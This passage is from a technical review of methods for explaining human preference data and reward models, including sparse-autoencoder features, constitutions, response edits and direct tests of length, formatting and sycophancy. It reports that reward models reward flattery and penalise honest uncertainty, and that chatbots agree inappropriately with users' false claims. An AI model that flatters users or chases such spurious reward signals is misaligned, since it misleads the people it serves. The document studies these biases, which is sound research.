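Movva and colleagues conclude that the methods can be complementary, with WIMHF finding more specific patterns and ICAI finding broader principles. The joint regressions support this, since 21 of ICAI's principles remained significant alongside WIMHF's features. The evidence that WIMHF finds more specific preferences is fairly good, but the margin of 43 to 28 would probably have been smaller if the same judge had marked both lists.

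### A list of principles is not a decision rule

Two of ICAI's original authors, Arduin Findeis and Robert Mullins, also worked on the 2026 critique by Clifford and colleagues. Its main argument is that a constitution doesn't say what to do when principles conflict. Suppose a constitution has three principles, which are correct on 70%, 60% and 60% of the pairs they apply to. The first favours the tuxedo response and the other two favour the thrift-shop response. A majority vote picks the thrift-shop response, while a rule that follows the most accurate principle picks the tuxedo. If we treat the principles as independent and weight each by the log-odds of its being correct, the total in favour of the tuxedo is

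$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} - 2\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.85 - 0.81 = 0.04,$$

which gives it a 51% chance of winning. All three methods follow the same constitution.

ICAI normally leaves this decision to a language model that reads the constitution and picks a response. Clifford and colleagues tested how much the method of deciding matters by holding the principles fixed and comparing the language model with four explicit rules. They used three datasets and six language models, with 30 principles in each constitution. The table shows the average percentage of annotators' choices that each method reproduced on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. ICAI+ is their refined version of ICAI.

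| How the principles are combined | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the constitution | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Many small decision trees (LightGBM) | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original ICAI principles, the language model and the majority vote picked the same response in only 73% of pairs. The language model was more accurate than the vote, but Clifford and colleagues argue that this makes the constitution a weaker explanation. When the principles are vague or don't cover a pair, the model can use its own idea of a good answer, and the resulting accuracy is wrongly attributed to the constitution.

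ICAI+ tries to improve the principles themselves. It tests each candidate on up to 100 pairs and drops those that rarely apply or are barely better than chance. If a principle is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it after seeing pairs that it got right and wrong. The results often contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the prompt asks for brevity. With these principles, the language model and the majority vote agree on 78% of pairs and reproduce annotators' choices almost equally well. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher accuracies than its table, 67% and 66%.)

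Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered an original ICAI principle relevant, they voted for the same response 72% of the time. A single model's votes matched across repeated runs 81% of the time, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73%. Stronger models might agree more, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on about 80% of votes, while every pair that included the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed on 67% or less.

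Models also propose different principles. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each reproduced about 66% of choices, but DeepSeek's included showing an understanding of the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's included not mentioning earlier recipe failures. A developer who read only one constitution would get a misleading picture of what PRISM annotators reward.

### What a regression over features solves

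A regression avoids the problem of combining principles because it gives each SAE feature a weight and turns the sum of the weighted activations into a probability. The same inputs always produce the same answer. A regression also has no built-in preferences, so if it predicts choices well, the information must come from the features, whereas a language model can predict many choices without any constitution.

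A model that adds up the evidence from each principle suits this kind of data. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote over $d$ principles exactly, where $d$ is odd. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 end points. A regression can reproduce the same vote with 29 equal weights, and it can also learn that some principles deserve more weight.

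But WIMHF's published lists don't provide these weights, because each effect comes from a separate regression. A reader who has only the lists faces much the same problem as the reader of a constitution. Even a joint regression would need interaction terms to express an exception such as "unless the prompt asks for brevity."

Disagreement between models affects WIMHF less, because the SAE computes its activations without querying a language model. It still affects the descriptions, which GPT-5 writes and GPT-5 mini checks, so a description that passes might mean something different to another model or to a person. Movva and colleagues could measure this by having a second model repeat the fidelity check.

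Different lists can explain the same data, and this problem affects WIMHF just as much, because changing the seed can change its features, much as changing the language model changes the proposed principles. Predictive accuracy alone can't show that either method's list is the right one.

Regression isn't limited to SAE features, though. Findeis and colleagues suggest extending ICAI by weighting its principles with a regression, and Movva and colleagues already combine both kinds of feature in their joint regressions. A regression would settle how to combine ICAI's principles, but the votes would still depend on which language model produced them.

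### Named dimensions that people can edit

Wojtowicz and colleagues also ask a language model for reasons, but they don't tell it what anyone chose. In their method, weights to words, they show the model two options and ask for reasons to choose each one. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions and describes both ends of each, such as "emotionally neutral" and "highly emotional" for films. The model then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding that best matches these comparisons.

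This step uses no labels, so its output is closer to WIMHF's measurable preferences than to a constitution. The dimensions are still those a language model identifies as relevant, whereas an SAE learns its features from how responses differ.

The named dimensions allow people to correct what the model infers about them. After someone picks a film, the screen might state that they love emotional depth, and they can reject or change that statement. The model then fits the person's weights $\theta$ by minimising

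$$-\sum_{t} \log \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\,u_t^\top \theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $u_t$ records how the two options in choice $t$ differ on the named dimensions, $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and $\bar\theta$ is the set of weights implied by the person's edits. The first term favours weights that fit the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the edits. A larger $\mu$ gives the edits more influence.

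Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in accuracy on choices the model had not seen.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
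| Adding edits that accept or remove an inference | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding edits that change its strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random dimensions are a weak baseline. Principal components did as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on moral dilemmas, so naming the dimensions didn't reduce accuracy and improved it only on the dilemmas.

People preferred the summaries based on their edits in every condition, including the film condition in which accepting or removing inferences did not improve accuracy. Chatbot users might likewise prefer a preference profile they had edited, even if it predicted their choices no better. Their approval would therefore not be enough to show that the profile was accurate.

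Neither experiment used chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to them only to measure how well its dimensions covered the differences between responses. Fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure and clarity, captured only 6% of the variation, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three domains. Most of the fifteen are qualities a researcher would think to test anyway. Letting people edit their preferences is promising, but WIMHF's more specific features may be a better starting point for chatbots.

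### Patterns written as code

A description written as a computer program can't mean different things to different models. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns as short code expressions that are true or false of a text, such as whether it contains a particular word. The first model sees examples without their labels. A second language model checks that each expression matches its description and sends faulty ones back for repair.

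UNMASK then splits the data in two, looks for patterns associated with a label in one part, and keeps only those that are also significant in the other. This guards against chance findings. WIMHF could use the same safeguard by choosing its strongest features on half of the pairs and estimating their effects on the other half.

Ravuru and Srivastava developed the method mainly for text classifiers, such as models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In a standard dataset for that task, the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86, but a trained model might not rely on it. To find out, UNMASK has a language model remove a pattern from a text while keeping the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. This test confirmed that one classifier relied on nine of ten patterns, and that another trained on the same data relied on six.

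They also ran the discovery and validation steps on RewardBench 2 as a qualitative case study, and report finding interpretable spurious correlations. They did not run the editing step there, so the results don't show that any reward model uses those patterns. RewardBench 2 also has designated correct answers, so a pattern in it may reflect how its makers built it rather than what annotators like.

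Code can easily detect patterns such as a list or a stock phrase, but it would struggle with many of WIMHF's features. A program could search for "eco-friendly", but it would miss a response that recommends borrowing a suit from a friend to avoid waste. The editing step doesn't have this limitation, so a developer could use it to test whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment penalises talk of sustainability.

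## Reading the reward model instead of the data

A developer who tested whether a reward model penalises talk of sustainability would learn about the model, not about the annotators whose choices trained it. WIMHF describes what the annotators rewarded, using an SAE to break down differences between response embeddings. To study what a reward model learned from the annotators, researchers instead use an SAE to break down the model's internal activations.

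A reward model can learn something different from what annotators rewarded. Training can miss a rare preference or replace a specific one with a cruder rule. The model also starts out as a pretrained language model, so it may carry associations that no annotator supplied.

For example, a 2024 post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored a fake link below an irrelevant fact about Paris. A commenter then found 1,139 pairs in the training data in which only one response contained "https://", and that response lost 83% of the time. Annotators may have had good reasons to reject these responses, such as links that led nowhere, but the model had learned to penalise the characters that make up a link. WIMHF would probably not list this preference, because its dictionary has only 32 features and the preference concerns fewer than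 1% of pairs.

The reward model can penalise the phrase "I don't know" more than the preference labels justify. When only one of two responses contains the phrase, that response wins 42% of the time, close to the 43% implied by WIMHF's estimate for expressing uncertainty on HH-RLHF. A 42% win rate corresponds to a penalty of about 0.33 in a reward model's score. In one of the post's examples, removing the feature for "I don't know" raised a response's score by 1.2. The post chose examples with large effects, so the typical penalty is probably smaller.

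### Early work on small models

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) finetuned three small language models to write positive text. They knew the reward exactly because it came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They trained SAEs on the five layers that finetuning had changed most. They then used a probe, a simple model trained to read information out of activations, to estimate how much reward the language model associated with each word.

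The probes got the sign of the rating right for 76% to 92% of words, but the rank correlation between their estimates and the true ratings was below 0.1 for all three models. For "precious", the probe estimated −0.81 when the true rating was 2.7. A wrong estimate could mean that the language model had not learned the rating, or that the probe could not extract it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be too simple for the task.

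They also finetuned models on HH-RLHF, where a probe that only had to separate good texts from bad ones was right at least 99.9% of the time. But the texts were rewrites that differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, so a language model that had never seen the preference data might separate them just as easily. Switching features off gave more direct evidence. When Marks and colleagues switched off the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to positive sentiment, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but did not change in the third.

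The 2024 post applied the idea to a reward model with seven billion parameters. It used SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six layers. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too much computing, so the post first approximated each feature's effect on the score, then removed the 300 most promising ones in turn. Besides the penalties for links and "I don't know", it found a penalty for repeated text and a reward for pleasantries. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

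Removing the relevant features usually accounted for only part of each effect. The search also covered just the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000. Another commenter asked whether someone could have found the same quirks by reading high-scoring responses and editing them, without an SAE. The post doesn't make this comparison and lists a baseline as future work.

### Scoring responses from features

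SARM, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, makes the SAE part of the reward model. They first train an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it reads ordinary web text, using only the last token of each sentence. They then discard the layers above and attach the SAE's encoder in their place. The score is a weighted sum of the feature activations:

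$$R(p, r) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i.$$

Training on 80,000 preference pairs adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the layers below the SAE, but not the encoder. GPT-4o then describes the features. For example, a feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one for ethical considerations has +0.00071.

A developer can change what the model rewards by changing a weight. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised the scores of the correct responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts and left other scores largely unchanged. Reversing LMArena labels also made a reward model favour safe responses, but that required training a new model. *SAFER* (2025) instead finds safety features inside an existing reward model and uses them to guide changes to the preference data, either to corrupt the data deliberately or to clean it.

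SARM's scores are easier to break down than a normal reward model's, but the breakdown is long. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for each response, so comparing two responses can involve up to 384 contributions. WIMHF describes a pair with about four features. The meanings of SARM's features may also shift, because training changes the layers below the encoder while the encoder stays fixed. The feature descriptions can be loose too. For example, one of the three sample texts for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line inviting further questions.

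SARM's readability did not reduce its accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. About two thirds of that lead comes from one category, "Ties", and SARM did slightly worse on factuality and safety. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so what the SAE had learned contributed to SARM's accuracy.

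Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, need much less training because they leave the language model unchanged and use a ready-made SAE. For each feature $j$, they compare how often it is active in chosen and rejected responses:

$$s_j = \Pr(z_j > 0 \mid \text{chosen}) - \Pr(z_j > 0 \mid \text{rejected}).$$

SparseRM keeps the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest. For a new response, it measures how strongly the language model's activations point in each of these 256 directions, and a small network turns these measurements into a score. Trained on about 1,000 labelled pairs, SparseRM was the most accurate of five reward models on questions about truthfulness and beat most of the others on PKU-SafeRLHF. It trained fewer than 1% as many parameters.

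Since Liu and colleagues don't train the language model on the preferences, the selected features show which of the model's existing concepts predict the labels. That is closer to WIMHF's question than to SARM's. But the comparison of frequencies doesn't control for length. The small network can also combine the 256 numbers in complicated ways, so its scores don't divide neatly into one contribution per feature.

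### Switching off a bias

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use features to correct existing reward models. They target the preference for Markdown, which WIMHF also found among LMArena voters. A language model wrote 500 responses with Markdown, then copied each one with only the markup removed. Sun and colleagues measured how much more active each feature in a ready-made SAE was in the Markdown version. They selected ten features, favouring those with a large average difference that varied little from pair to pair.

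When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero and passes the SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer. Sun and colleagues tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles.

| RM-Bench split | Which response has the better formatting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
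| Normal | Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | The incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on the Easy and Hard splits. SteerRM narrowed the gap between them from 42 points to 30, so it removed less than a third of the effect of style. Sun and colleagues overstate this result when they say that the corrected models score responses solely on their content. The autoencoder's reconstruction also changes scores by itself, by about 0.65 to 1.14 at the layers they used, even with every feature left on. A fair baseline would therefore include the reconstruction but keep all the features.

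Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, without an SAE. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that the SAE is necessary. But two models went from favouring formatted responses to strongly favouring plain ones, and one of these scored 21% on the Easy split and 82% on the Hard split. This looks like overcorrection, so a smaller subtraction might have worked better.

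SteerRM tests a bias that somebody has already named, so it can't discover new ones. It also doesn't settle whether a preference for Markdown is a bias, since LMArena voters may find formatted answers easier to read.

### A feature that tracks something else

The two responses in each of Sun and colleagues' matched pairs differ only in formatting, so a feature that separates them very likely responds to formatting. A feature that separates chosen from rejected responses is much easier to misread, because those responses differ in many ways at once.

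Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found this in their own results. Hoping to find features of good reasoning, they trained an SAE on a language model's activations as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They measured how well the features separated the two groups using the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly distinct ones. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and rose to 0.79 with only the features that individually separated the groups.

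Much of that rise comes from choosing features because they separate the groups and then measuring the separation on the same solutions. Nagilla and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. A classifier that counted words and phrases, with no access to the activations, had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Three facts about each solution (its length, whether it finished its reasoning section and whether it put a final answer in a box) gave an average AUC of 0.70, though this varied widely between test splits. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Checking for the box alone would give an AUC of

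$$\frac{0.99 + (1 - 0.69)}{2} = 0.65.$$

The features therefore mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. Nagilla and colleagues also tested a ready-made SAE trained on ordinary text, and none of its features separated the groups well enough to pass their threshold.

The rewards in this study came from reinforcement learning, not human votes, but the same mistake is possible with preference data. SARM has a positively weighted feature that GPT-4o described as calculations and programming. Two of its three sample texts end with a boxed answer, so the feature may reward finishing the problem. A developer could easily repeat Nagilla and colleagues' checks on any feature that seems to represent quality, by testing whether length, layout or a few stock phrases predict the label equally well.

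### Editing a response and scoring it again

A more direct check is to change the response and see what happens to the score. For a trait $m$, such as mentioning sustainability, the effect on one response is

$$\Delta_m = R(p, r_{+m}) - R(p, r),$$

where $r_{+m}$ is the same response with the trait added. A reward model can score any text, as often as a developer likes, so both terms are available. An annotator's past vote covers only the original pair, so testing an edited version on people means collecting new votes. If a language model voted instead, the result would describe that language model.

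*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits without an SAE. A language model, the explainer, reads two responses that a reward model has scored and proposes traits that might account for the difference in score. Another model adds each trait to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A trait passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The paper then trains the explainer to prefer passing traits to failing ones.

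On new pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's traits passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% of those from an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes. More than half of even the best explainer's traits were therefore wrong, or at least unconfirmed.

In one example, a user asked for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. Both responses were wrong, but the one that worked through its steps to reach 24 scored 4.8, while the one that just stated 4 scored 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first response lowered its score by 3.6, more than the 2.4-point gap between the two responses.

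It is difficult to make edits that change only one thing at a time, as they must. To test whether a reward model favours direct answers, He and colleagues edited a confused response about whether cattle can fly so that it began by saying they cannot. The score rose by 2.7, but the edit also made the response clearly correct. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect edits intractable and uses a language model's approximations instead. *RATE* (2024) reduces the problem by removing the trait in one rewrite, restoring it in a second, and comparing the two rewritten versions, so the rewriter's incidental changes to grammar or tone tend to cancel out.

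He and colleagues used their explainer to find six suspect traits that one reward model favoured, including padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added such traits to rejected responses and finetuned three reward models to keep preferring the chosen ones. On a benchmark of misleading responses, one model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but finetuning it on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised accuracy to 76.2%. Across the three models, ordinary data alone produced about 60% to 70% of the improvement.

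An edit can show that a trait causes a higher score, whereas WIMHF's regressions cannot show that a trait causes annotators' choices. However, an edit doesn't show that annotators wanted the trait. For example, the reward model penalizes links, but annotators may have rejected the responses containing them for other reasons.

Studying the data and the reward model together would show which patterns in the labels the model learned. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) starts on this by training a WIMHF-style SAE to also predict how a reward model memorised each pair. The features differed clearly between kinds of memorisation on PRISM but hardly at all on Community Alignment, probably because one model wrote all of Community Alignment's responses. A developer could also take WIMHF's 31 descriptions for Community Alignment, edit each trait into and out of a few hundred responses, and compare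 the changes in the reward model's score with the changes in win rate.

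## Comparison with hand-written hypotheses about length, style and sycophancy

To test a hand-written hypothesis, a researcher first defines a numerical measure for each response. For length, the measure is a word count. For formatting, a program can count headings, list items and bold phrases. For sycophancy, an LLM judge has to read both the user's message and the response to decide whether the response agrees with something the user said.

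The usual test is a regression on existing labels. With $m_\Delta$ for the measure in response A minus the measure in response B,

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta\, m_\Delta + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big),$$

which is WIMHF's regression with a hand-written measure in place of an SAE activation. Like WIMHF's, it can't establish that the attribute caused the choice. The alternative is to edit a response so that only the attribute changes, then ask new annotators to compare the two versions. This gives much better evidence of cause, but it requires new votes, and clean edits are as hard to make here as they are when testing a reward model.

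### Length

Length is the easiest hypothesis to test because a word count is exact, quick to compute and available for every pair. Movva and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, call length a well-known preference in many datasets. They control for it in every regression instead of trying to discover it, so their results show how annotators respond to each feature at equal length. The coefficient on the difference in word counts, $\gamma$, tests the hand-written hypothesis about length, but the paper doesn't report it for any of the seven datasets.

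The final version of the paper adds that, without the control, "length-like" features emerge as expressed preferences. This is plausible, but the paper reports no results without the control, and the appendix it cites for the claim covers changes of embedding model and random seed. The version Movva and colleagues posted in October 2025 introduces the control without making this claim.

The lists of features give some indirect evidence that WIMHF can discover length as a measurable preference without a hand-written hypothesis. The length control enters only the regressions, so the SAE can still pick up differences in length. Six of the seven lists, all but Community Alignment's, contain a description that refers to length, such as "gives terse responses" on LMArena and "gives verbose, detailed response" on HH-RLHF.

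A word count is still a much better measure of length than these features. The feature for verbose responses is active in 25% of HH-RLHF pairs, whereas almost any two responses differ in word count. Some descriptions also combine length with quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a brief reply "without explanation or guidance" loses 28 points, but annotators may have objected to the missing guidance more than to the brevity.

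Controlling for length also has a disadvantage, because an attribute can win votes partly by making a response longer. At equal length, a response with Markdown wins 59.5% of the time on LMArena. Suppose that formatted responses are typically longer than their rivals by half a standard deviation of the length difference, and that $\gamma = 0.4$. In a typical pair, the formatted response would then win

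$$\sigma\big(0.77/2 + 0.4 \times 0.5\big) \approx 64\%$$

of the time, a change in win rate of 28 points instead of 19. The lower figure is the better estimate of what annotators think of formatting. But a reward model trains on the pairs as they are, so the higher figure may be a better guide to how it will score typical formatted responses.

### Formatting and assertiveness

Five of the seven datasets have at least one feature that is mainly about formatting, although nobody specified formatting in advance. The five are LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, the Tulu mixture and PKU-SafeRLHF. Avoiding Markdown loses 13 points on the Tulu mixture, and one feature for prose without numbered lists loses 12 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research on formatting, including a 2025 study of format bias by Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues.

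A hand-written measure can be more precise than a learned feature. WIMHF's Markdown feature covers headings, lists and bold text together, so its 19-point effect could come from any of them. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* gives the example of a response with several paragraphs and headers, which combines formatting with length. A researcher who counts headings, list items, bold phrases and words separately can give each its own coefficient. If annotators liked lists but didn't care about bold text, a developer could train a chatbot to use lists without bold text.

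Discovery has an advantage here too, because it can distinguish between kinds of missing formatting that a program counting list markers would treat as the same. Community Alignment has one feature for prose instead of lists (−48 points) and another for prose without an outline or letter template (−35). The second concerns requests for drafted text, where users may have wanted a document they could fill in.

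Assertiveness is harder to measure than formatting because it involves judging a response's wording. Movva and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of overconfidence, by Zhou and colleagues and by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. Their own lists include features related to assertiveness for every dataset except the Tulu mixture. For example, a definitive answer gains 8 points on Reddit, while cautious, noncommittal framing loses 21 on LMArena.

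Several of these features combine hedging with something else. The HH-RLHF feature covers expressing uncertainty and deflecting the question. On PKU-SafeRLHF, giving a definitive answer "instead of hedging or refusing" gains 9 points, but a separate feature for hedging and tentative language also gains 3. The 3-point gain is probably not significant, since only seven of the 16 features on that list are significant and ten have larger effects. Even so, it suggests that the 9-point gain may come more from not refusing than from not hedging.

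A hand-written test could treat hedging and refusing as separate attributes. It could also use questions with known answers to check whether the uncertainty in hedged answers was justified. To isolate the effect of the wording more directly, a researcher could take some correct and some wrong answers, add "I'm not certain, but" to a copy of each, and ask annotators to choose between the two versions. If they preferred the unhedged version even when the answer was wrong, that would be good evidence that the labels reward overconfidence.

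### Why response embeddings miss sycophancy

Sycophancy, unlike length, depends on the user's view as well as the response. Suppose 1,000 users say remote work makes people more productive, and another 1,000 say it makes them less productive. Each user chooses between a response that praises remote work and one that criticises it, and 70% choose the one that agrees with them. The response that praises remote work wins 700 times in the first group and 300 times in the second, which is half the time overall. A feature for praising remote work would therefore have no estimated effect, even though agreeing with the user raises a response's win rate from 30% to 70%.

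In symbols, let $v$ be $+1$ for users who favour remote work and $-1$ for users who don't, and let $a$ be the response's position on the same scale. The log-odds that the annotator chooses response A are then

$$\beta\, v\,(a_A - a_B).$$

The SAE receives information about $a_A - a_B$ but not about the user's view, $v$. If both views are equally common, the effects cancel. If 80% of users favoured remote work, the favourable response would win 62% of the time, and WIMHF would report a 24-point preference for praising remote work. Sycophancy can therefore look like a preference about the subject in the lists for datasets such as PRISM, where many users discuss their values.

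Responses sometimes reveal what the user said. Movva and colleagues point out that "For a trip to Rome under $1000" in a response implies the user's budget, and "You're right" implies the user made a claim. An SAE could learn a feature for such phrases, but none of the 160 descriptions in the seven lists refers to agreeing with the user's view. The closest are expressing affirmation or good wishes, which has no effect on HH-RLHF, and answering without redirecting, deferring or challenging the premise, which gains 1 point on Reddit.

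In their comparison across datasets, Movva and colleagues use the label "anti-sycophantic" for a description of responses that take a critical stance and emphasize harms and negative consequences. This description is a poor measure of sycophancy because a critical response can still agree with the user. For example, a response that criticises landlords agrees with a user who is angry at theirs.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether including the prompt improved predictions of annotators' choices. The average AUC was 0.717 with the responses' embeddings alone, 0.722 with the prompt added, and 0.726 with terms for interactions between prompt and response. These averages probably cover all seven datasets, because the five in the main analysis average 0.703 with responses alone. The interaction terms helped more on HH-RLHF, where they raised the AUC by 0.027.

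The small gain from adding the prompt is weak evidence about sycophancy. The paper describes this test in two ways. In the main text, the embedding model takes each response together with its prompt, so subtracting one embedding from the other would remove much of the prompt's contribution. In an appendix, the regression uses the prompt's embedding alongside the difference between responses. This doesn't help a linear model, because the order of the responses is random and the prompt alone can't predict whether A or B is preferred.

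Interaction terms are a better test because they multiply information about the prompt by information about the responses, as in the formula above. The gain on HH-RLHF suggests that some preferences there depend on the prompt, but these could equally be preferences about when to refuse. Two embeddings of 1,536 numbers each have about 2.4 million possible pairwise products, and Movva and colleagues don't say which they used. For future work, they suggest an SAE that takes the prompt into account or feature weights that depend on it.

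### What a direct test of sycophancy found

Before WIMHF, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) cites that paper among those suggesting that preference data may reward responses that validate the user. It also cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found more social sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets, though the differences were small.

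Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that agreement is a problem only when it is inappropriate. A chatbot should agree with true statements but challenge false claims and unrealistic self-assessments. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of LMArena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,787 in which the user made at least one claim.

An LLM judge gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then scored each response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. A response counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The judge matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 examples, and it did about as well on 99 more that five experts had labelled.

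The table shows how often the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did. The fifth column leaves out ties, so it is on the same scale as WIMHF's change in win rate, but it doesn't control for length.

| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Tie | Chosen response agrees less | Difference without ties (points) | Difference in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
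| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +18 | +2.3 |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +18 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +5 | +0.1 |

Among pairs that differ in agreement, agreement has about as large an effect as Markdown on LMArena. On HH-RLHF, its effect is larger than the largest one WIMHF lists, which is 14 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak because the overall difference is at most 10.6 points when ties are included, but many of WIMHF's features are also absent from most pairs.

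This doesn't prove that WIMHF missed the strongest preference in HH-RLHF. The two analyses use different samples, and agreeable responses may also be longer. The agreement scale has levels for clarifying questions and neutral replies, so it overlaps with features that WIMHF did find, such as deflecting the question. A regression on the agreement score, WIMHF's features and length would show how much agreement adds beyond the other two.

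Most of the preference for agreement doesn't appear to reward false claims. The difference falls to 2.3 points or less when only inappropriate agreement is counted. Annotators also tended to reject responses that challenged a valid claim. On LMArena, this tendency was about twice as large as the preference for inappropriate agreement (4.1 points against 2.0). A simple feature for agreeing with the user would combine both tendencies, so removing it from the data might produce a chatbot that contradicts people who are right.

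The preference for agreement also differs greatly between kinds of claim, which the overall figures don't show. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it is 23 points on LMArena and 3 on HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against agreement. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the LMArena result is probably real, but the direction of the other two is uncertain.

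Community Alignment comes out best. Three of the researchers, Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, also helped create that dataset. The team suggests that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged responses with values in mind, while LMArena voters chose what they personally liked. The result holds in the English conversations, the only ones WIMHF covers, where the overall preference for agreement is 0.7 points.

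A chatbot could still be sycophantic even if the labels did not contain this preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models and found that placing a description of the user directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. Analysing preference data could not reveal that problem.

### Correct answers

Correctness also depends on both the prompt and the response. The answer $v = -1$ is right for some equations and wrong for others, and two worked solutions that differ only in the final number are likely to have similar embeddings. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers before training their SAEs.

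The paper describes this filter in contradictory ways. The main text says that Movva and colleagues removed objective questions and kept ambiguous ones, but an appendix says they removed pairs in which a language model had marked both responses as subjective, which would do roughly the opposite. The appendix is probably wrong, since the lists contain many features about opinions and advice and none about mathematics, but anyone reproducing the study should check the code.

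The filter also left in some tasks with a checkable requirement. On the Tulu mixture, one feature covers responses that add content instead of giving a required one-word label, and it loses 11 points.

A hand-written test is better than sparse autoencoder features for measuring correctness. A program can mark each response right or wrong by comparing it with an answer key or, for code, by running tests. The regression can then include correctness alongside length and formatting. If the regression omits correctness and correct solutions tend to show more steps, annotators may appear to like the steps when they mainly wanted the right answer.

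### Rare attributes

WIMHF's lists include a few rare features, such as failing to give substantive information about Israel and Palestine, which is active in 2% of PRISM pairs. But with only 32 features, the SAE will leave out most differences this uncommon. Researchers can hand-write a measure for any attribute, however rare, and apply it to every pair.

Naming the attribute in advance also lowers the amount of evidence needed. Suppose that responses with some attribute win 60% of the time. A single test at the 5% level requires a result 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which a 60% win rate reaches with about

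$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

pairs. With a correction for 32 tests, the threshold is about 3.16 standard errors and the number rises to 250. For an attribute that appears in one pair out of a thousand, that is the difference between a dataset of 96,000 pairs and one of 250,000.

This advantage depends on knowing what to look for. The penalty for links in HH-RLHF applied to fewer than 1% of pairs, and a simple search for "https://" could have found it. But in the 2024 study of a reward model, that search came only after an SAE had drawn attention to links.

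### What a prepared list would miss

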